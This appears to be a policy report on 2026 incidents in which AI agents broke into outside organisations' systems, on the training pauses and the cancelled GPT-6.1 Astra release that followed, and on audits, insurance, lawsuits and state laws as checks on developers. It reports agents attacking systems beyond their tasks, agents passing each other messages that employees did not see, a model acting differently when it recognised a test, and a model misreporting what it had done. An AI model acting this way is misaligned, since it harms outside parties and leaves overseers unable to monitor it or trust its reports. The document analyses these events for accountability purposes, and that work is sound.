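From July 2026, several developers disclosed that their AI agents had entered or misused other organisations' computer systems, mostly during tests or training. The table draws on *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) and on reports about the pauses that followed.

| Made public | Developer | Outside party | Date of incident | What followed |
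|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face, an AI company, and four other services | July | Two-week pause in some training |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Three organisations | Not stated | Anthropic contacted them |
| 5 August | Meta | One company | Not stated | Meta blamed a misconfigured test |
| 18 September | Google | Three companies | May | Google confirmed the breaches after a newspaper's inquiry |
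| 24 September | OpenAI | Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | The prime minister complained of late notice |
| 25 September | OpenAI | US government websites | Summer | OpenAI warned the agencies |
| 9 October | Anthropic | A Philadelphia police website | 18 July | Anthropic changed its training |

Most of the known damage was small. The Australian government said that nobody's personal information had been accessed, and the Philadelphia police system marked a false tip about a murder as spam. Mascellino counts a fourth breach by Anthropic's models. The research group Transluce found failed attempts to hack Canada's national archive in May and June. The attempts resembled the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce did not confidently attribute them to the company.

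OpenAI had missed warning signs. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI's agents had been cooperating for months before the Hugging Face breach, leaving each other messages that employees didn't know about. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called closely monitoring such records "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI replied that it had closely monitored only the work it considered riskiest. According to Fortune (2026), it learned of the breach a week after it happened.

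A warning from one developer might also have helped the others. Google's and Meta's models got out during tests run by Irregular, a security testing company. Irregular said the fault in Meta's case was one Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Google's breaches came first, in May, but the public learned of them only in September. In 2023 Google had promised to share information about dangerous capabilities with other companies and governments. It isn't clear when Google discovered the breaches or whether it told anyone privately, so outsiders can't tell whether it kept that promise.

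### Pauses in training

In response to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused AI development for safety reasons for the first time. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on the latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, while smaller experiments and product work continued.

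At about the same time, on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Forlini writes that OpenAI's own framework had committed it to pausing model development at this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. This paused a significant amount of work on Astra, but OpenAI allowed training and tests that met the new requirements to continue.

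The pause was costly, though nobody outside OpenAI knows the total. Experts told Forlini that just the computing used to investigate the breach had probably cost $4 million to $15 million. Under the new rules, monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. The weeks-long delay to Astra probably cost much more than the investigation. OpenAI could have tried to relax its requirements under the clause about careless rivals, but it slowed down instead.

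OpenAI's first pause began in July, after the breach and before the company announced its finding about Astra, so the breach, rather than the promise, probably caused it. The framework better explains the extra restrictions on Astra that followed. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Four days later it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, judged its safeguards sufficient for release and called it "our most aligned model to date".

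A company can keep its promise to wait for adequate safeguards and still misjudge whether they are adequate. By late September OpenAI had released the model as GPT-6 Astra, and the UK's AI Security Institute had tested it in simulations. The institute found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). Astra often appeared to recognise that it was in a simulation, so it might have behaved differently in real use. In one of OpenAI's own tests, however, it had made no attempts to attack systems outside its task, while its predecessor had done so 56 percent of the time.

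Anthropic also paused some training, although its policy did not require it in these circumstances. In mid-August it argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). About two weeks later it disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. Its pause probably overlapped with OpenAI's, so each company lost less ground to the other than it would have by pausing alone.

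OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Only OpenAI can judge when it has met that condition. Earlier that month, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now runs an AI standards organisation, had told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions.

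### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It had done worse than its predecessor in tests of whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and whether it accurately reported what it had done. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was meant to power ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex.

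OpenAI had promised in August to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, but it didn't announce a pass mark. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether GPT-6.1 failed a test that OpenAI had fixed in advance or whether managers decided against a release after seeing the results. Failing a fixed test would be better evidence that the promise had constrained the company.

The cancellation came a day before OpenAI's annual conference for software developers, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI kept the underlying model and continued to work on its behaviour. In mid-November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked second among all models. The cancellation left OpenAI without a new flagship for between two and seven weeks, which is a real sacrifice in a fast-moving market but a much smaller one than the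 word "scrapped" suggests.

### Why they held back

**Law** does not explain the first pause well. TechSpot notes that OpenAI announced its slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down. But the two-week pause had already begun when Sanders made the threat, so the threat can at most explain the announcement and later measures. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Existing law may have mattered more, because developers already risked fines in California and, from August, in the European Union. Ignoring a known fault would also put a developer in a much weaker position if a victim later sued.

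OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, which could make another hacking scandal very expensive. Ortutay's timeline lists no pauses by Google or Meta, which were already publicly traded. That would fit if the planned share sales explain the pauses, but Google and Meta's disclosed incidents were also less serious than the Hugging Face breach. Investors also don't always reward caution. Jackson points to signs that they were reacting badly to talk of safety problems, which also makes it less likely that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 for publicity.

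Employees also had some influence. Several senior people working on safety and ethics had recently left OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause. More than 1,100 employees of leading developers had signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow AI development. Employees who threaten to resign can put more immediate pressure on a company than legislators who threaten to regulate it, since legislators must first pass a law.

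The simplest commercial explanation is that an unreliable agent is a bad product. A business that uses an AI programmer wants it to follow instructions and report honestly what it did, and GPT-6.1 did worse on both. An AI developer also has its own reasons to stop agents from roaming through its research systems. This resembles the chemical industry, where self-regulation reduced accidents but not pollution. AI developers delayed models when the danger also threatened their own products and reputations, while Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause, which would mainly have benefited the public.

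Some of the restraint may still come from conviction. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety. Jackson believes many people in the industry sincerely fear what they are building. A developer acting from conviction should also hold back when nobody is watching and no sale is at stake, but outsiders rarely see those decisions.

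### Decisions that outsiders never see

Suppose developers face ten decisions in which keeping a promise would hurt their business, and they keep it in five. If they announce four of the five cases of restraint, and journalists discover only one of the five breaches, the public knows of four kept promises and one broken one. If developers keep quiet about restraint because announcing a cancelled model would reveal their plans, the public might learn of one kept promise and four broken ones. Developers would appear to keep 80 percent of their promises in the first case and 20 percent in the second, though the true rate is 50 percent in both.

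Developers sometimes disclose problems late or not at all. Fortune reports that an unreleased model that OpenAI had not named played a key part in the Hugging Face breach, and without the breach the public might never have heard of the model. Anthropic disclosed its training pause only afterwards. Google's breaches became public through a newspaper, and some of the other incidents through Transluce. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Many may be trivial, but the handful of public cases can't be a representative sample.

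Visible breaches also tend to be less important than hidden ones. The public could see that Google's report and xAI's framework were late, but it cannot see when a company skips or weakens a test. Anthropic's first policy called for tests with a sixfold safety margin, so that they would give warning well before a model became dangerous. The company reviewed its own conduct in 2024 and admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish that margin. It considered the risk minimal, and outsiders would not have known of the gap if it had not disclosed it.

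Anthropic has since promised to commission an outside review about once a year. The review covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its safety decisions were right. Employees can report violations anonymously. The company must promptly tell its board about any confirmed violation that poses a material safety risk, but telling the public is optional.

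## Auditors, insurers, customers and courts

Outsiders can make a developer keep a voluntary promise only if they can detect a breach and penalize it. Few can do both. An auditor may read a company's confidential records but can't fine the company. A court can award damages, but it usually hears of a problem only after someone has been harmed.

### What an AI safety audit examines

Suppose a developer has promised to test whether each new model can help people make biological weapons before releasing it. An auditor would ask for the test records, compare their dates with the release date, and find out who approved the release and what they knew. To check the results, the auditor could repeat some of the tests on the same version of the model. A broader audit would also cover security, for example which employees can copy the model's weights.

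Much of this evidence has to exist before the auditor arrives. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026), an opinion piece in an accounting magazine, calls the proposed federal FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward. But it argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records that companies keep as events happen. An auditor who has to reconstruct a release decision months later without such records depends heavily on the memories of the people who made it.

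No single profession does all of this work today. Research groups such as METR and security firms such as Irregular test models. Assurance firms, which check companies' controls for a fee, certify AI developers against international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how companies manage AI risks. One of these firms, Schellman, certified Anthropic under that standard in January 2025. Like the audits in the chemical industry, this certification covers a company's management system and doesn't establish that a particular model is safe.

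Some organisations are trying to combine the two kinds of expertise. The American accountants' professional body and AIUC, a company that insures AI agents, now offer a joint product. It pairs a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, which testers repeat every quarter. Illinois has gone further and made audits of AI developers compulsory. But its statute describes "a profession that does not exist", according to Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*

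Evaluators have influenced developers mainly by publishing what they find. METR, for example, could publish its disagreement with Anthropic over the automated research threshold, but it could not make the company act on it. An auditor whose report stays inside the company has even less influence.

A company that hires its own auditor can also replace one who criticises it. An auditor who would never lie may still give a client the benefit of the doubt or agree not to examine an awkward subject. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

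### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy for this conflict in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many highly polluting plants there had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the plant's pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the system had strict formal safeguards. The regulator certified auditors and could withdraw the certificate of any who reported inaccurately, and an audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants could reportedly buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, often less than it cost to take the measurements, and some auditors had apparently skipped some of them.

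The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions and lasted two years. The researchers randomly chose half the plants in each region for a new system with four changes:

1. Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned to it at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency repeated some of the auditor's readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Every reading had a 20 percent chance of an unannounced check.
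4. From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the agency's.

The agency has only a one-in-five chance of checking any given reading, but if the checks are independent, it will check at least one of an auditor's ten invented readings 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29 percent of audits, often placing it just below the limit. Under the new system, they were 80 percent less likely to report false compliance, which implies a rate of about 6 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from better auditors.

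About six months after the last audit, researchers measured pollution at all the plants and found that it had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) in the reformed group. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants that far exceeded the limit.

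Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They found non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

### The auditor clause of the 2026 accord

The White House accord calls for each signatory to hire an external auditor or evaluator. Its arrangements resemble Gujarat's old system more closely than the reformed one.

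| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, reformed system | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund, at a fixed rate | The developer |
| Who checks the auditor | The regulator, but seldom | An independent agency, at random | Nobody named |
| What an inaccurate auditor risks | Decertification, mostly on paper | Lower pay | Nothing specified |
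| Who must receive the report | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | A committee of the developer's board |

In some respects the accord is weaker than Gujarat's old system, in which auditors needed qualifications and a certificate, and the regulator received their reports. Gujarat's plants responded to a regulator that could punish them. Without one, even an honest audit under the accord might change little.

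Two audit firms criticised the clause in November 2026. Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, pointed out that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) gives the example of an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report on controls that their own firm helped to design. Customers might take the report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai would require assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before starting work, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review.

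Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN similarly argued in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that a credible audit market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

Both firms would profit from such rules. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, and a requirement for accreditation would keep out cheaper rivals. Schellman had also already certified one of the six signatories, so it would have been an obvious candidate for the new work. But Gujarat's experience supports the firms' main point. Plants there could buy a report for less than the measurements cost, so an honest auditor had to charge more than a dishonest one.

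The six companies could adopt some of the Gujarat reforms without a law. They could pay into a common fund, let an outside body assign auditors at random, and allow a second evaluator to repeat a random sample of the tests. Random assignment would require several competent auditors to choose from, who may not exist yet. Repeating an AI test is also harder than repeating a pollution reading, because developers often change their models. A company would have to keep a copy of the exact version the auditor tested.

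American financial auditing is a less radical model. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but since 2002 a separate body has decided who may audit public companies, investigated poor work and imposed fines. An auditor that is too lenient with a client therefore risks being fined or barred from auditing public companies.

### Insurers

An insurer can ask to see a developer's safeguards before it offers cover, and can charge more if they are poor. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $100 million claim. The insurer must charge at least $1 million a year to cover the expected cost. If better monitoring halves the risk and the insurer can verify it, the premium can fall by $500,000. The developer would then save money by installing any monitoring that cost less than $500,000 a year.

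This only works if the insurer can estimate the risk. If the chance of a claim might be anywhere between 0.1 and 5 percent, the right premium might be anywhere between $100,000 and $5 million. Many businesses also use the same few models, so a single fault could produce thousands of claims at once. An insurer may reasonably respond by excluding AI from its policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, made optional exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026.

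Unclear liability makes AI risk harder for insurers to price, and a developer that expects to escape liability has little reason to buy cover. Hadfield and Freedman go further in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, arguing that insurers cannot price AI risk until the law makes clear who is liable for what. That is too strong, since some insurers already sell AI cover.

Large developers also depend less on insurers than nuclear operators do. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright lawsuit. A company that can pay such sums from its investors' money can ignore an insurer's conditions. There appears to be no public case of an insurer making a frontier developer delay a model.

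Insurance covers only part of the damage from the worst risks. A developer can't pay out more than it owns, so neither it nor its insurer has a financial reason to guard against losses beyond that amount.

### Customers, investors and employees

A large business customer can demand documents, test a model and write safety terms into a contract. It has a strong interest in whether a model leaks its data or deletes its files, but much less in whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon, because it would suffer only a small share of that harm. Customer pressure is therefore most useful for risks that affect customers.

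Governments could use their own purchases to protect the wider public. Hadfield and Freedman suggest that agencies buy only from developers that have passed an independent check. The US government has already attached conditions to AI contracts, but for another purpose. A July 2025 executive order told agencies to require that the language models they buy follow principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

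A powerful customer can also punish a developer for keeping its own rules. In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic lift its restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A developer with fewer other customers might have complied.

Investors usually see only what a company chooses to show them, except when it sells shares to the public. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly issued shares can sue if the company's registration statement was false or misleading about something important, generally without proving that the company intended to deceive them, so careless claims about safety become risky. In November 2026 Anthropic announced in a filing for investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. But a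 company can satisfy these laws by warning investors of a danger without reducing it.

Investors have also opposed the people responsible for restraint. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors pressed for his return, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. The board reinstated him within five days. The episode is weak evidence about safety rules, because the board had not accused him of breaking a particular safety promise. But it shows that a board's formal authority may have little effect when investors and staff oppose it.

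Employees can see broken promises that outsiders would miss, but companies can discourage them from speaking. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the condition after the report. California's Senate Bill 53 now forbids large developers to retaliate against certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. It gives less protection to employees who report that the company has broken a minor promise.

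### How a promise acquires legal force

**Deception law** can be used to punish a company for misleading people about its own rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. In the late 1990s, US law required few websites to have a privacy policy, but the FTC began taking action against companies that broke the policies they had published. A first case usually ends in an order about the company's future conduct, and the company can be fined heavily for breaking that order. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty for violating it.

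The same reasoning could apply to a safety framework. If a developer falsely advertised that outside experts had tested a model, the FTC would have a straightforward case. Its case would be much weaker against a developer that had promised "appropriate" tests, because the agency would first have to establish what "appropriate" meant. Courts also often treat general statements, such as a claim to put safety first, as boasts that no sensible buyer would rely on.

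Deception law also doesn't oblige a company to keep a promise forever. A developer may be deceiving its customers if it secretly skips a test required by its framework, but generally not if it deletes the test from the framework before releasing the model. The law therefore encourages companies to write vague rules and to be open about weakening them.

The FTC does not appear to have brought a deception case against a frontier developer over a broken safety commitment. At the signing of the accord, President Trump left the FTC out when he named the agencies that could deal with bad actors, as Duball noted. Five days later he chose its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, to help lead the administration's new AI task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Stan reports that Ferguson also attended the December meeting at which the companies accepted deadlines. He should know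 exactly what they promised, but an official who helps run a voluntary scheme may hesitate to sue its members.

Under **negligence law**, courts judge whether a company took reasonable care, whatever it had promised. By a formula the American judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 opinion, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. For example, a $100,000 test that would remove a 1 percent chance of a $50 million loss prevents an expected loss of $500,000, so a company that skips it is negligent.

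Voluntary promises can affect this judgement. If most developers test their models for a danger, a plaintiff can argue that a reasonable developer would have done so. But following industry custom is not a complete defence. In a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm, Hand found the tugs unseaworthy because they lacked working radios, though few tug owners supplied them at the time.

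Courts often let plaintiffs use a company's own rules as evidence against it, although breaking an internal rule doesn't by itself prove negligence. Allowing this evidence can help an injured person, but it gives the company's lawyers another reason to keep ambitious promises out of its framework.

**Contract law** offers the most certain remedy, but to the fewest people. A company's promise to the president or the public is generally not a contract, because nobody has given the company anything in return. A hospital that buys access to a model could make the promise binding by writing it into the purchase agreement. The hospital could then claim damages if the company skipped an agreed test, but a person outside the agreement who was harmed by the model usually could not.

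### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged, among other things, that the company had compressed months of planned safety tests of its GPT-4o model into a week. Such a claim makes a company's own test schedule evidence of whether it took reasonable care.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, brought a broader case against OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, after an investigation that he had widened to consider criminal charges, according to *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026). The suit alleges that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety, failed to warn people of its dangers, designed and marketed it negligently, and created a public nuisance by releasing it without proper safeguards. It relies partly on Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade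 Practices Act, which gives the state powers similar to the FTC's.

In September a federal judge returned the case to the state courts, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. On 28 September Uthmeier asked the circuit court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues.

According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), Florida wants OpenAI to stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy. It also wants OpenAI to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and to stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to hold users' attention.

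Florida's motion to halt ChatGPT development uses OpenAI's voluntary statements as evidence, both its disclosures about its agents and its leaders' public support for slowing down. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the state argues. But supporting a rule for every developer is different from agreeing to stop alone. OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

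Some of the requests fit the case better than others. A court that finds a company misled consumers can readily order it to stop. An order against developing new models goes much further, and a judge would have to decide what counts as an independent guardrail because no statute defines one. The state would also have to connect the agents' intrusions to harm in Florida. Walker and Lotz report that most of the incidents that companies and researchers had investigated were not known to have caused real-world harm.

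By early December the court appeared not to have ruled on the injunction, so the suit has not yet shown that a court will hold a frontier developer to its safety claims. Even so, OpenAI and its rivals now have to consider how a prosecutor might use anything they publish. That may make their promises more accurate, but it may also lead them to disclose less.

### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes giving private inspectors public authority instead of leaving them dependent on their clients. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed AI rules, and that companies that write their own make choices about acceptable risk that belong to the public. Under their proposal, a government would decide how much risk is acceptable and buy in the expertise needed to write the detailed rules.

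1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve it.
3. Each company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and switch later.
4. The private regulator writes rules, monitors the company and penalises violations. It might, for example, analyse data from the cars to detect dangerous driving before an accident.
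5. The government measures the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

Private regulators would compete on cost and convenience, but would have to keep their standards up to hold a licence. Competition would also reward a regulator that invented a better or cheaper way to inspect AI. The government could oversee perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and a regulator licensed in several countries could spare its clients from meeting each country's rules separately. Both authors had ties to the industry, Clark as a co-founder of Anthropic and Hadfield through a listed affiliation with OpenAI.

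Legislators have mostly considered a voluntary version. Under a bill in Ohio, courts would presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if it had submitted to a licensed "independent verification organization", unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Hadfield and Freedman support this approach, and Freedman's nonprofit, Fathom, promotes it. California's Senate Bill 813 proposed a similar legal benefit for certified developers in 2025 but did not become law that year.

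A reward of this kind would attract developers that fear lawsuits, but a careless developer could still decline to take part. If the checks were poor, a developer could gain the presumption by passing an easy inspection, and an injured person would then have a harder case than before. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related scheme in which government and industry set standards together and private firms compete to audit companies against them. That would at least prevent each auditor from choosing its own standard.

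The main danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Suppose a private regulator can gain $10 million in fees by demanding fewer tests, but will lose a licence worth $30 million if the government notices. If the chance of detection is one in five, the expected loss is $6 million and leniency is profitable, but if the chance is one in two, the expected loss is $15 million and exceeds the gain. The system therefore depends on the government's willingness to inspect private regulators.

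Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that governments have failed at overseeing private regulators before. Credit rating agencies faced no formal government oversight and little liability for their errors before the 2008 financial crisis. The Federal Aviation Administration had too little money to supervise Boeing's work on the 737 MAX properly. Hadfield and Clark hope that private regulators will expose rivals that cheat, and that fees from industry will pay for part of the oversight.

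Frontier AI would be an especially difficult market for private regulators. Hadfield and Clark warn that competition may fail if only two or three companies make a given kind of AI. If the six signatories of the 2026 accord were the customers, three private regulators would have an average of two clients each, and a regulator with two clients would lose half its business if one left. The government would also struggle to measure results, because it can't judge a regulator of biological weapons risks by waiting for an attack, the way it can count car accidents every month.

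In the Gujarat experiment, plants lost the right to choose their auditor, and reporting improved. This suggests another difficulty for regulatory markets, which rely on companies choosing their private regulators to give those regulators a reason to innovate. A government could let companies choose and still repeat a random sample of each regulator's tests, but it would then need staff who could test frontier models themselves.

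## How voluntary commitments become law or delay it

A voluntary commitment can lead to a law or take the place of one. Companies may try out a practice, legislators see that it is workable, and a statute then makes it compulsory. A commitment can also persuade enough legislators or voters that a law is unnecessary, as in the forestalling model.

If voluntary commitments serve as drafts of later laws, statutes should contain duties that companies had already accepted. If commitments substitute for laws, some bills must have failed that would otherwise have passed. The first claim is easier to test because company policies can be compared with statutes. Testing the second requires knowing how legislators would have voted without the commitments, which nobody can observe. Both claims can be true of the same commitment, which might make a mild law easier to pass and a strict one harder.

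### California's Senate Bill 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), builds on company practice. Legislators declared in it that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

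The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These duties concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

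A large developer has four main duties:

1. Publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, such as capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company.
2. Follow that framework.
3. Publish a report on each new model no later than its release, with a summary of the risk assessments and their results. A system card is enough if it contains this information.
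4. Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

The attorney general can sue a developer that fails in any of these duties for up to $1 million per violation.

The third duty closes a gap in the 2023 White House commitments, which set no deadline for reports on new models. In 2025, Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks late. A large developer that did the same with a covered model in 2026 would break California law.

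The second duty makes a company's own words a legal standard. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had complied. A year earlier the dispute would mainly have been about OpenAI's reputation. Under the new law the attorney general could have taken OpenAI to court, though no such case appears to have followed.

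But the law only requires a company to describe its thresholds and doesn't specify what they should be. A developer can also loosen its framework at any time if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore lawfully drop its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, a month after the law took effect.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to a California Legislature analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause harm, among other changes. In the final text, for instance, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents apparently injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, so that part of the definition would not have required OpenAI to report the incident. OpenAI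 might still have had to report it if the agents had deceived its monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

The fine is also small for the companies that matter most. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.01% of that revenue. The legal fees and bad publicity from a lawsuit would hurt it more, and a court's finding that it had broken its own safety rules might worry customers.

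### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original text allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports Governor Kathy Hochul's objection that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

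Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes her compromise with the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores. They took much of the wording from California's law but kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. They also lowered the fines and dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the amended act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. That power may matter more than the fines, because the office can make duties more precise without a new statute.

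California's law helped New York's governor weaken a stricter bill. Because that law grew out of company practice, voluntary frameworks may have limited what New York required, even though they didn't prevent the state from legislating.

In Illinois, by contrast, Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the two earlier laws. The act is the first to require an annual audit by an independent third party with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days, the developer must publish the report, with any redactions, and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

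| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025; amendments in March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

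The laws are similar enough that DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a "de facto national compliance standard". A developer could satisfy most of their requirements by following the strictest version of each. For example, reporting every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. This weakens the complaint that developers face a patchwork of contradictory state rules, at least for catastrophic risks.

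The sponsors of the three laws don't think legislation is enough. On 3 September 2026, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, called on all frontier developers to negotiate an agreement, verifiable by outsiders, to pace AI development immediately. The five legislators, who included Scott Wiener of California, wrote that such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, but that they did not see it as a replacement for government action.

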